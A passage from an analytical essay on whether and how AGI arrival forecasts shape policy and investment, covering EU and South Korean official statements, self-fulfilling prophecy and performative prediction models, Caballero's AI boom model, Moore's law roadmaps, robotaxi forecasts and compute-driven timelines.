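In November 2025, more than 70 AI scientists asked her to retract the statement, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The National (2025) reported that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said she had relied on remarks by Amodei, Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. All three run companies that profit when governments expect a lot from AI.

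A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in 2026, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. That is hard to reconcile with "now we expect", although "approach" human reasoning is a vague enough milestone that the two statements could be consistent.

Her date may have been roughly right. In September 2026, OpenAI's president said that AGI had arrived, though others disagreed. But the scientists also objected to her evidence, and a politician who repeats a forecast from someone selling the technology has poor grounds for it, even if it comes true.

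The date probably didn't change her decision. She had many other reasons to want a more flexible budget, and her case would have been almost as strong without the sentence about AI. When the Commission proposed the budget that July, Euronews (2025) listed the crises that had strained the old budget, including the pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, high energy prices and natural disasters.

The date she gave also fits badly with her proposal, since the next budget starts two years later, in 2028. To plan for 2026, she would have had to look for money in the current budget. But the size of the change in the forecast did support her proposal, because fixing a budget seven years ahead is a bad idea if expectations can shift by 24 years in the meantime.

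Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two of the critics, argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that forecasts like hers do affect EU policy. They note that the letter had gained more than 200 signatures, and that the Commission's main AI plan expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The EU also wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and they point out that data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

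If the prospect of AGI made that target larger, a forecast has changed a decision at considerable cost. But the EU might want the same capacity for the AI that companies already use, and Shrishak and Birhane don't show what the target would have been without that prospect. They also cite a €7 million project to give Commission staff a generative AI tool, which could be worthwhile or wasteful regardless of when AGI arrives.

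On 27 August 2026, South Korea's deputy prime minister and science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told a strategy meeting that AGI was only a matter of time and that the country should start preparing its technology, infrastructure and institutions. OhmyNews' report on the meeting, *배경훈 "AGI 시대 도래, 시간 문제... 기술·기반시설·제도 준비해야"*, adds that leading experts expect AGI in the early to mid 2030s.

Speakers at the meeting proposed more computing power, wider government use of Korean AI models, protection for young workers, and rules for sharing AI's burdens and benefits. So far, the forecast has put AGI on the science ministry's agenda, but the ministry said it would work out the policies later. Most of the proposals would make sense whether AGI came in 2031 or 2036.

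Twelve days later, Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee, said that the period until 2030 was "at least" a golden time for competing in AI, and that consistent policy was therefore very important (안, 2026, *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*). His date was for a race between countries, not for AGI. The South Korean president's five-year term also ends in 2030, which may have influenced the choice of date. The date also served as an argument for keeping existing policies.

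One way to tell whether a date matters to a government is to see whether officials have to revise their plans when it changes, as NIST is doing with its schedule for retiring old encryption. Von der Leyen didn't say what the EU would do differently if AI approached human reasoning five years later than she expected, and her call for flexibility would have been the same.

### If organisations set the pace

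All these plans would need different dates if AI changes society much more slowly than it improves. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that it will. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. Two of them set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

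Their example is medicine. AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and eight to test. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the total falls from thirteen years to nine. If the government also found a safe way to halve the testing time, the total would fall to five. A health minister could therefore gain as much from reforming trials as from better AI, and she has some control over the trials.

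Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who only point out that trials are slow and people who assume superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, so that it can withstand AI harms that other safeguards fail to prevent. That work is useful for most possible arrival dates, but it takes a long time, so expecting AI to affect society late is no reason to delay it.

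Their view is most reassuring for an employment minister. If they are right, AGI might exist for years before most firms had reorganised around it. But a new firm that uses AI from the start has nothing to reorganise, and it could take customers from slower rivals. Sarma and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI automates a wide range of office work so quickly that retraining can't help. Slow reorganisation is less reassuring for a security minister, because a criminal with a dangerous AI model doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change.

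Kapoor and colleagues want early warnings too. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research, since many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will automate AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. AI has improved rapidly at tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended research.

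A slow-moving economy would also make triggers more useful. If AI could complete long software projects five years before mass layoffs began, instead of two, the minister could wait for that sign, spend three years building her payment system and still finish two years before the layoffs. The trigger would then cost her $400 million instead of $1.3 billion.

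## How a forecast can bring about what it predicts

A forecast of when AGI will arrive can change the date, because AGI will arrive only if people pay for its development, and how much they pay depends partly on when they expect it. Suppose a widely believed forecast moves from twenty years to five. Investors may decide that AI companies are worth more, so the companies can raise more money to spend on researchers, chips and data centres. If a lack of money was slowing them down, AGI then arrives earlier than it would have without the new forecast.

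Any of these steps can fail. Investors may not believe the forecast, or they may believe it but only buy existing shares from each other, which gives the companies nothing directly. Researchers may face a problem that more computing power doesn't solve. A government that believes the forecast may slow the companies down, so the same forecast can both attract money and delay AGI.

### Hastening AGI and making a forecast true

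The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) defines it as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. Merton's example was an imaginary bank in 1932 that was sound but rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, and the bank failed because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once. Predictions about Halley's comet cannot come true in this way, because people's beliefs do not affect its orbit.

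Merton thought such prophecies lead to a "reign of error", because whoever started the rumour can point to the failed bank as proof. An AGI forecaster whose date comes true could mislead people in the same way. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes a test, which is to ask what would have happened if people had believed something else. Suppose AGI would arrive in 12 years if nobody published a forecast. Here are four things that might happen after somebody does:

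| Published forecast | Actual arrival | What the forecast did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9 years | Hastened AGI, but was wrong |
| 9 years | 9 years | Fulfilled itself |
| 12 years | 12 years | Was right, but changed nothing |
| 12 years | 15 years | Defeated itself |

The forecaster who said AGI was five years away brought it forward by three years, though her date was still wrong. The forecaster who said nine years brought it forward by the same amount, so people who worry that forecasts speed up AI have as much reason to worry about the first forecast as the second.

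Biggs adds that a prophecy is self-fulfilling only if at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening, a condition Merton left implicit. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, but they know this is why, so Biggs doesn't count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A company head who tells investors that AGI will arrive by 2030 if they fund it has given them a plan, as long as they understand the condition. But if they think AGI will arrive by 2030 anyway and invest to profit from it, their investment may cause the arrival they think they are only predicting.

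False beliefs have only a limited ability to make themselves true, even in banking. Biggs reports that runs forced some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, but he found little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Banks that failed in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for Merton's story, had been weaker beforehand than those that survived. Large depositors knew more about the banks' finances and kept their money in the sound ones. In another study he describes, researchers reversed the popularity rankings on a music website. Users then downloaded more of the worst songs, but over time the very best songs climbed back up the rankings.

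### When only one date is correct

A simple model shows why a forecast can hasten AGI without coming true. Let *F* be the number of years in a published forecast that investors believe, and suppose that

years until arrival = 6 + 0.4*F*

If investors expected AGI immediately, they would pay for everything the companies could use, and AGI would still take six years to arrive. For each year later that investors expect AGI, they spend less, which delays it by 0.4 years.

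| Published forecast (years) | Arrival (years) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 12 |
| 20 | 14 |

A forecast is correct when *F* = 6 + 0.4*F*, so 0.6*F* = 6 and *F* is 10. If the forecaster publishes 5, AGI arrives in 8 years, which is two years earlier than if she had published 10 but three years later than she said. A forecaster who wants AGI soon therefore has a reason to publish a number below 10, even though that forecast will be wrong.

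Whether the 10-year forecast fulfils itself depends on what investors would have believed without it. If they would have expected AGI in 20 years, AGI would have taken 14 years without the forecast, so the forecast came true only because the forecaster published it. If they already expected AGI in 10 years, publishing the forecast changed nothing.

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a forecaster can allow for people's reactions. They proved that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and doesn't jump as the forecast changes.

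To see why, suppose that forecasts and arrival times both lie between 0 and 50 years. If the forecaster publishes 0, AGI can't arrive earlier than forecast, and if she publishes 50, it can't arrive later. So as she raises her forecast from 0 to 50, the arrival time starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it. If the arrival time never jumps as the forecast changes, the two must be equal at some point in that range.

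The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would need to know how people will react, including how far they will believe her. Suppose investors had expected AGI in 20 years and move only halfway towards whatever she publishes. If she publishes 10, they expect 15, and AGI arrives in 12 years. The correct forecast is now 12.5 years, because investors then expect 16.25 and 6 + 0.4 × 16.25 is 12.5. Even if she understood the technology perfectly, her forecast would be wrong if she misjudged how far investors would believe it.

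She could find the answer by trial and error. Suppose again that investors believe her fully. She tries a forecast of 5 years and works out that it would lead to arrival in 8. She then tries 8, which would lead to 9.2, and 9.2, which would lead to 9.68. Each attempt removes 60% of the remaining error, so her forecasts approach 10 years.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this procedure succeeds in machine learning, where the same problem arises. For example, if a bank predicts that a customer will default, it may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. The bank then retrains its model on the new data, which changes the interest rates again. They call a prediction performatively stable if it is the best prediction of the outcomes that follow when people act on it.

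They proved that retraining leads to a single stable prediction if

ε < γ/β

ε is the most that outcomes can shift when the prediction shifts by one unit. γ and β describe the penalty for being wrong. It must curve upwards at least as fast as γ, and its slope must not change faster than β. If the penalty is the square of the error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. In the example, ε is 0.4.

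For AGI forecasts, the method works if moving the forecast by a year always moves arrival by less than a year. Suppose instead that, over some range, a forecast of *F* years leads to arrival in 1.5*F* − 5 years. A forecast of 10 is still correct, but a forecaster who starts with 9 gets 8.5, then forecasts 8.5 and gets 7.75, moving further from 10 each time. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that a stable prediction exists under weaker conditions, much like those of Grunberg and Modigliani, but then there may be several stable predictions, and retraining may never reach any of them.

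### When two dates are correct

A one-year change in the forecast probably doesn't usually move AGI's arrival by more than a year. But the effect might be larger near a point where many investors change their minds together. Suppose they want their money back within ten years, so they fund the work only if *F* is at most 10. Suppose also that AGI arrives in 8 years if they fund it and in 25 if they don't.

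| Published forecast (years) | Do investors pay? | Arrival (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | 8 |
| 8 | Yes | 8 |
| 10 | Yes | 8 |
| 12 | No | 25 |
| 25 | No | 25 |

Two forecasters who agree about every technical fact could predict arrival in 8 years and in 25 years, and whichever forecast investors believed would come true. Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy doesn't quite fit this case, because it requires a belief that is false to begin with, and neither forecast is. Biggs extends the definition to "arbitrary" beliefs, where a different belief would have created a different reality.

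Grunberg and Modigliani's proof doesn't cover this example because of the jump at 10 years, although some forecasts in it do come true. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some critics consider smooth reactions so unrealistic that the proof rarely applies. With many investors, though, the jump may disappear because their limits differ. Suppose their limits range evenly from 9 to 11 years, each has the same amount of money, and the delay grows in proportion to the money missing. Forecasts of 8 and 25 years still come true, but so does a forecast of about 9.1 years, because 7% of investors drop out and this delays AGI by just over a year.

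This third date is unstable. If the forecaster publishes 9.2 years instead, arrival slips to 9.7 years. If she then revises her forecast to 9.7, about a third of investors refuse to pay and arrival slips to about 14 years. If she revises again to 14, nobody pays and arrival slips to 25 years. Had she published 9 years at the start, everybody would have paid and AGI would have come in 8 years.

If the limits range more widely, from 6 to 14 years, the early forecast no longer comes true. A forecast of 8 years persuades only three quarters of investors, so AGI takes more than 12 years, and only a forecast of 25 years comes true. An early forecast can therefore fail even if most investors find it attractive, because it may need the support of nearly all of them.

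Whether a forecast brings about what it predicts also depends on how investors respond to each other. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. An investor who stays out of AI because she expects others to build too many data centres is a hermit. If everybody is a tracker, a forecaster can create the outcome she predicts as long as everybody believes her, so her main difficulty is credibility. Hermits make the outcome harder to create, because they invest less when they expect others to invest more.

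If more than one forecast could prove accurate once published, a forecaster also needs a reason besides accuracy to choose between them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives the example of a student who hears that he will probably fail an exam, stops studying and fails. A prediction that he would pass might have been accurate too, if he had heard that instead. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks the world would be unprepared for AGI in 8 years might prefer to publish a forecast of 25 years, provided investors would believe it.

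Using probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Suppose whatever chance she gives of AGI within ten years becomes the true chance, because she persuades that share of investors. She would then be right whether she said 50% or 90%. But the average squared error would be 0.25 for the 50% forecast and only 0.09 for the 90% forecast, because forecasting 50% makes the outcome less certain. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecast can pass a demanding test of whether its probabilities match what happens and still have the largest average error of any available forecast.

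### When no date is correct

Governments can react to a forecast in the opposite direction to investors. Suppose AI companies would build AGI in 5 years, but governments will impose a pause that delays it to 15 if a forecaster they trust publishes 5 years or less. No date she publishes can then be correct. If she publishes 5, AGI takes 15 years. If she publishes 15, governments don't pause and it takes 5. A forecast of 6 also avoids the pause, so it is wrong by a year.

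If she proceeded by trial and error, she would alternate between 5 and 15 forever. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar example to show that a stable prediction need not exist. Their outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 with each retraining.

Merton called a forecast that prevents its own fulfilment a "suicidal prophecy". Suppose a forecaster predicts that a technology will arrive in 5 years, the forecast prompts a pause, and the technology arrives after 15. She will look foolish, although she was right about what would have happened without the pause. If she was trying to give governments more time, the forecast succeeded.

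She could avoid the contradiction by publishing two dates, 5 years without a pause and 15 with one. Both would be accurate whatever governments did. She could also publish a probability, if governments respond to it gradually. Suppose the chance of a pause always equals the published chance of arrival within 5 years. A forecast of 50% then leads to a 50% chance of a pause, and so a 50% chance of AGI within 5 years. But if governments always pause at 30% or above and never below it, no published probability would be accurate, because publishing 30% or more prevents arrival within 5 years and publishing less guarantees it.

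*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist for markets under uncertainty, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Caballero's model of an AI boom

In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero presents a model in which optimism about AI can change the economy permanently. Like the example with two correct dates, the model has two possible outcomes, but these are amounts of capital, and they arise from the way AI changes saving. Caballero published the first version of the paper in January and later changed its central argument, but the basic mechanism is the same in both versions.

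It begins with share prices. Let *q* be the market value of a company's equipment divided by what it would cost to replace. When *q* is high, companies gain by building more, so total capital grows each year by

ψ ln *q* − δ

ψ measures how strongly companies respond to prices, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. In Caballero's numerical illustration, ψ is 0.4 and δ is 5%. Capital then stays constant at a *q* of about 1.13 and grows by 5.5% a year at 1.3.

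Each new machine usually earns less than the one before, because there are only so many workers to use them. But AI equipment can do workers' tasks, so companies can add AI labour and ordinary machines together, and for a while the return on new capital doesn't fall.

The income from AI labour goes to the people who own the equipment. Workers in the model spend everything they earn, while owners save more as they get richer. When they save more, the long-run interest rate falls:

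interest rate = ρ/(1 + θ*W*)

*W* is the owners' wealth, ρ is how impatient they are to consume, and θ is how much they value wealth for its own sake. When the interest rate is lower, owners accept a lower return, so maintaining more capital becomes worthwhile. That capital makes them even richer, until companies run out of useful ways to deploy AI and returns fall again.

With these forces, the economy can settle in either of two lasting states. The capital figures below come from Caballero's illustration, which he didn't fit to real data, and the other columns follow from his formulas:

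| | Capital | Long-run interest rate | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low state | 1.15 | 3.0% | 67% |
| Threshold | 1.28 | 2.9% | 65% |
| High state | 1.53 | 2.6% | 62% |

The threshold is precarious, like the forecast of 9.1 years. An economy with slightly less capital than the threshold tends to fall back to the low state, and one with slightly more can grow towards the high state.

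### From justified optimism to excessive optimism

In the January version, investors can start the boom without being wrong. They become optimistic together, share prices jump, and companies build. As AI spreads, its owners save more and interest rates fall, which justifies the prices investors paid. But if investors lose confidence halfway, prices fall, companies stop building, and the pessimists turn out to be right. Caballero called this a "possibility argument" and didn't claim that actual AI share prices were fully rational.

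Caballero's draft of 13 May described the boom as rational but fragile. By 11 June, Caballero had concluded that rational investors would keep the economy in the high state but would not move it there from the low state.

The July version explains why the transition is difficult. When share prices rise, owners become richer on paper, but the economy doesn't yet produce more. To build more equipment, they have to consume less, which they will do only if they expect a high return. Interest rates therefore rise during the boom. An investor who knew the true return on capital in the low state would not pay enough for shares to start the boom.

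Caballero therefore has investors believe in an additional return that doesn't exist. In his illustration, they must overestimate the return by at least 0.29 percentage points a year for the move to be possible at all, and his successful example starts with 5 points. The mistake also has to last. As investors see actual returns, they reduce their estimate of the additional return, *x*, according to

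*x* after *t* years = *x* at the start / (1 + *ht*)

where *h* is how quickly they learn at the beginning. If *h* is 0.05, they still expect 4 of the 5 additional points after five years, and the boom succeeds. If *h* is 1, they expect only 0.8 points by then, and the boom fails.

Once capital has passed the threshold, prices can fall without undoing the change, because rational investors will maintain and expand what the optimists built. If investors learn the truth before then, prices crash and capital gradually shrinks back to its old level.

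| | January version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the boom | Investors become optimistic together | Investors overestimate returns |
| Are the optimists right? | Yes, if confidence lasts | No, even if the boom succeeds |
| Interest rates during the boom | Fall | Rise, then end up lower than before |
| What ends the boom early | A loss of confidence | Disappointing returns before capital reaches the threshold |

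Caballero notes that the optimists in July may have started with a reasonable estimate under real uncertainty and then had bad luck. In January, a belief in high returns could come true because investors held it, but in July it leaves the economy with more AI equipment and the high returns never come. The July optimists are like the forecaster who published a forecast of 5 years and saw the technology arrive in 8.

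Neither version includes a date for AGI or any research that could produce it. A unit of AI equipment does the same amount of work throughout, so the high state has more AI than the low state but not better AI. An economy could reach the high state without ever building AGI, and researchers could invent AGI in the low state. Caballero's work therefore supports the claim that excessive optimism can leave behind useful data centres, but not the claim that a forecast of AGI by 2030 can cause AGI to arrive by then. That effect would also depend on how much research speeds up with more computing power.

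### Who pays for the mistake

In the July version, the owners of capital bear the loss. They consume less while they pay for the boom, earn lower returns than they expected, and see their shares fall when investors learn the truth. If the boom succeeds, they are richer than they were in the low state, though they may still regret what they paid.

In the model, a boom can't leave workers worse off, because wages only fall back to their original level if it fails. In Caballero's illustration, wages are about 3.5% higher in the high state, even though workers' share of total income is lower.

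This depends on some generous assumptions. In the model, workers own no shares, so a crash can't reduce their pensions. They all keep their jobs, even when AI takes over some of their tasks or construction stops. The model has no banks or bankrupt companies. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that bubbles around new technology can bring benefits if shareholders finance them, but that policymakers should worry if AI investment relies on bank credit. If companies borrow heavily to pay for data centres, a crash could hurt people who never invested in AI.

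The equipment may also lose its value faster than in Caballero's illustration, where 5% wears out each year. Wachter and Wachter assumed 25% in their study of AI companies' spending. If nothing were replaced, 77% of the equipment would remain after five years at the lower rate, but only 24% at the higher one. Buildings and power lines last longer than chips, so the rate for a whole data centre is probably somewhere in between. The faster the equipment wears out, the less time an economy has to benefit from it after a boom ends.

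### When a bet on an early date can fulfil itself

Betting that AGI will arrive early can help bring that about only if the bet changes how much work gets done. Suppose building AGI early would cost $500 billion, and a fund manager who expects it early buys $100 million of newly issued shares in an AI company. She has supplied 0.02% of the money. If she instead buys existing shares from another investor, the company gets none of her money, though a higher share price would let it raise money more cheaply later. A bet with another person about the date doesn't fund any research.

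She has more influence if others copy her. Suppose every dollar invested persuades others to invest another 50 cents, and each of those dollars does the same. Her $100 million becomes $200 million. If each dollar attracts another 90 cents, it becomes $1 billion, which is still only 0.2% of what the project needs. If each dollar attracts another dollar or more, the investment keeps growing until people run out of money or stop believing.

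Charles Ponzi's fraud in Boston in 1920 grew this way. He promised investors a 50% profit in 45 days from trading postal coupons, but never did the trading. He paid early investors with later investors' money, and they told their friends. According to Biggs, deposits quadrupled every month, and about 20,000 people invested in July alone. Ponzi's promises came true for a while because people believed them, but he never put the money into anything that could earn the promised profits.

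A large company such as Meta can raise the industry's total spending by itself if its managers come to expect AGI earlier. Its rivals may then spend more too, for fear of falling behind.

Money also has to be what is holding AGI back. Suppose AGI is ten years away, of which six consist of work that goes faster with more money and four of work that doesn't. If *m* is the amount of money compared with the present plan, and the six years shrink in proportion, then

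years until arrival = 4 + 6/*m*

If investors double the money, AGI arrives in 7 years instead of 10. To make a forecast of 5 years come true, they would have to spend six times the original amount, and no amount would make a forecast of 4 years come true. If only two of the ten years depend on money, rather than six, doubling it saves one year. These figures may be too optimistic, because when suppliers can't make more chips or turbines, extra money mostly raises the price of both.

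Finally, investors have to keep funding the work until AGI arrives. In the example with two correct dates, a forecast of 5 years persuades them to pay, and AGI would arrive in 8 years with continued funding. But if they conclude after 5 years without AGI that the forecaster was wrong, and stop paying, AGI may arrive much later. A forecaster who wants to hasten AGI might therefore do better to publish 8 years than 5, because investors who expect to wait 8 years won't be disappointed after 5.

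Companies can make their funding last longer by selling useful products along the way or raising money before they need it. Investors can also agree not to withdraw, but this helps only if everyone else who could end the project is equally patient, and the banks that lent to Aschenbrenner's fund were not.

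## Whether forecasts have moved the dates they predict

People often call Moore's law the best example of a self-fulfilling forecast in technology. It predicts that the number of components on a computer chip will keep doubling at regular intervals, and chipmakers planned around it for decades. Forecasts of self-driving cars were also confident and backed by billions of dollars, but the cars arrived years late and only in some cities. Both cases help in judging whether forecasts of AGI affect when it arrives.

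### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, drew a line through five data points and predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least ten years, which it roughly did. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. He expected the slowdown to begin by about 1980, once a new type of memory chip had used up the gains from clever design. The new chips failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and progress slowed almost at once.

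Mollick (2006) argues in *Establishing Moore's Law* that the law seems accurate because people kept changing it. Versions of the law use different doubling times: one year, two years or, in a popular version about chip performance, 18 months. Over ten years, these produce growth of 1,024-fold, 32-fold and about 100-fold respectively. If all three count as "Moore's law", very different growth rates can fit it, and it will seldom appear to have failed.

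The semiconductor industry's published schedules are easier to test because they gave dates. Intel could make smaller components only if other companies developed the materials and machines for them. Lécuyer (2020) writes in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted Moore's law throughout the industry and later set up the official schedules, called roadmaps.

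A schedule like this can speed up a technology without attracting any extra money. Suppose a new generation of chips needs new equipment from ten suppliers. If nine are ready in two years and the tenth takes three, the chips take three years and the nine gain nothing by finishing early. So each supplier has good reason to finish in two years if it expects the others to, but no reason if it expects them to take three. Either date could come true, and a roadmap that everybody trusts can move the industry from the later date to the earlier.

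Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, describes how American companies tried to speed up the arrival of new chips. In 1992 SEMATECH, a research consortium with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department, decided to cut the time between chip generations from three years to two. Chipmakers and their suppliers jointly worked out which technologies each generation would need, when each had to be ready, and which were most likely to delay the rest. The first official roadmap, in 1994, was still based on three-year intervals. But the next generation, with features 250 nanometres wide, arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap used two-year intervals.

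Intel reached 250 nanometres in 1997 and 14 nanometres in 2014, eight generations in 17 years. At the old pace of three years per generation, this would have taken 24 years, until 2021. If the roadmap caused the whole speed-up, it brought the 2014 chips forward by about seven years. It would also have made computing cheaper sooner, because the cost of a transistor falls by 21% a year if it halves every three years and by almost 30% if it halves every two.

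The roadmap probably wasn't the only cause of the faster pace. Flamm notes that growing worldwide competition also gave companies reason to hurry. His later paper, *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), shows that Intel was three years behind the makers of memory chips in 1991 and moved to two-year generations to catch up. He still thinks that explicit coordination apparently raised the pace for over a decade. As a Defense Department official, he had helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies, so he isn't a neutral judge of its success.

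Others doubt that expectations mattered much. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* presents industry executive Walden Rhines's argument that chips simply follow a learning curve, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. The cost of an electronic switch was already falling this way in the days of vacuum tubes, before Moore made any prediction. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law* argues instead that nothing about the law was inevitable and that engineers kept it going because they had come to expect it.

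Both could be partly right. A learning curve shows how much costs fall as companies produce more, but not when. If the roadmap led companies to build new factories sooner, they moved along the same curve faster.

The industry's shared belief in a two-year cycle could not sustain that pace once the work became too difficult and expensive. Processing a silicon wafer costs more with each generation, and the industry had counted on larger wafers to offset this around 2012, but they never came. The last roadmap, released that year, was incomplete, and Intel reportedly withdrew from the process around then. The two-year cycle ended in 2014, and by 2018 Flamm found that Intel's next generation was taking close to four years. Some people in the industry had long before called for a slower pace to improve profits, but no company wanted to slow down while its rivals might not. The difficulty and cost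 of the work seem to have finally slowed them.

### Self-driving cars

In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In August 2016, Ford promised fully autonomous cars for ride-hailing by 2021. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

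None of these forecasts came true. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, eight years after Brin spoke. Ford had pledged $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI, which closed in 2022. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its subsidiary Cruise before it gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024.

By September 2026, Waymo's service had reached 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it gave about 1.53 million driverless rides that month, or 51,000 a day. Its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Robotaxis are a real business in some places, but most Americans still can't hail one.

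Money doesn't seem to have been the main bottleneck. Ford and General Motors had plenty of it and still gave up on robotaxis. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and money alone could not restore regulators' trust. Waymo did, however, need its parent company, Alphabet, to cover many years of losses. The early forecasts, though wrong, may have brought robotaxis forward by attracting investors and engineers, but nobody knows when robotaxis would have arrived without them.

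Chipmakers could sell each new generation of chips and use the income to develop the next. The car companies couldn't do the same, because a car that drives itself 99% of the time still needs a driver, and the company has to pay for both the driver and the equipment. AI companies are more like chipmakers, since customers pay for models that are far from AGI. But some uses of AI may be more like driving, with little income until the last few mistakes are gone.

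### How much difference computing power makes

Investors who believe in an early AGI date can help bring it about mainly by paying for computing power. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how much progress would slow if computing power grew more slowly. They measure progress by a model's time horizon, the length, in hours of human work, of the software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the computing power that OpenAI used for research and training also grew exponentially.

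In their model, the time horizon depends on how much computing power a company uses for training and how efficient its algorithms are. Companies find better algorithms by running experiments, which need computing power too. Together with the two steady trends, this implies that

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

So if computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

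To test part of this, they looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use the same algorithms but were trained with different amounts of computing power. Those differences explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers had used the computing power. They consider this supportive but not decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

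They then used OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that path, AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years. If extra computing power also brings diminishing returns, even a 50% success rate on week-long tasks is delayed by seven years instead of two.

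These delays depend on the assumption that AI can't speed up its own development without a matching increase in computing power. That assumption looks less safe than it did in 2025. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the change, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But AI systems that do research also need computing power, so a shortage would slow them too.

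*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models international agreements to restrain AI, allows research to become more productive as AI improves. Its formula is

pace of progress = research productivity × √(computing power used for research)

Four times the computing power therefore only doubles the pace. The square root is an assumption and the paper applies the formula to the period after the Automated Coder, but it is useful for a rough calculation about any milestone. Suppose a milestone is four years away if research computing power doubles every six months, as total computing power does in the paper:

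| Research computing power | Years until the milestone |
|---|---|
| Ten times the plan throughout | 2.5 |
| Four times the plan | 3.1 |
| Twice the plan | 3.5 |
| As planned | 4.0 |
| Half the plan | 4.5 |
| Same start, but doubling only every year | 6.2 |
| Same start, but no growth | 21.6 |

Doubling the companies' computing power brings the milestone forward by less than six months, because they would have had that much six months later anyway. A lasting change in the growth rate moves the date much more.

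The effect of AGI forecasts on the date therefore depends on how much of the computing power exists because of them. If they account for a quarter of it, they have brought the milestone forward by about two months, and if they account for half, by just under six months. But if computing power would have grown only half as fast without them, they have brought it forward by more than two years.

Nobody has measured how much of the computing power AI companies buy is due to forecasts of AGI. The companies also buy it to serve paying customers and to keep up with rivals, and they might have bought much of it without any forecast. The forecasts could plausibly have changed AGI's arrival date by a few weeks or a few years.

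### Forecasters who control the money

The heads of AI companies have an obvious reason to announce early dates for AGI. An investor who expects it in three years would probably pay more for their shares than one who expects it in thirty. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, the largest such sale on record. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the moral concerns of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot be aligned with his self-interest, and points out that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay the listing.

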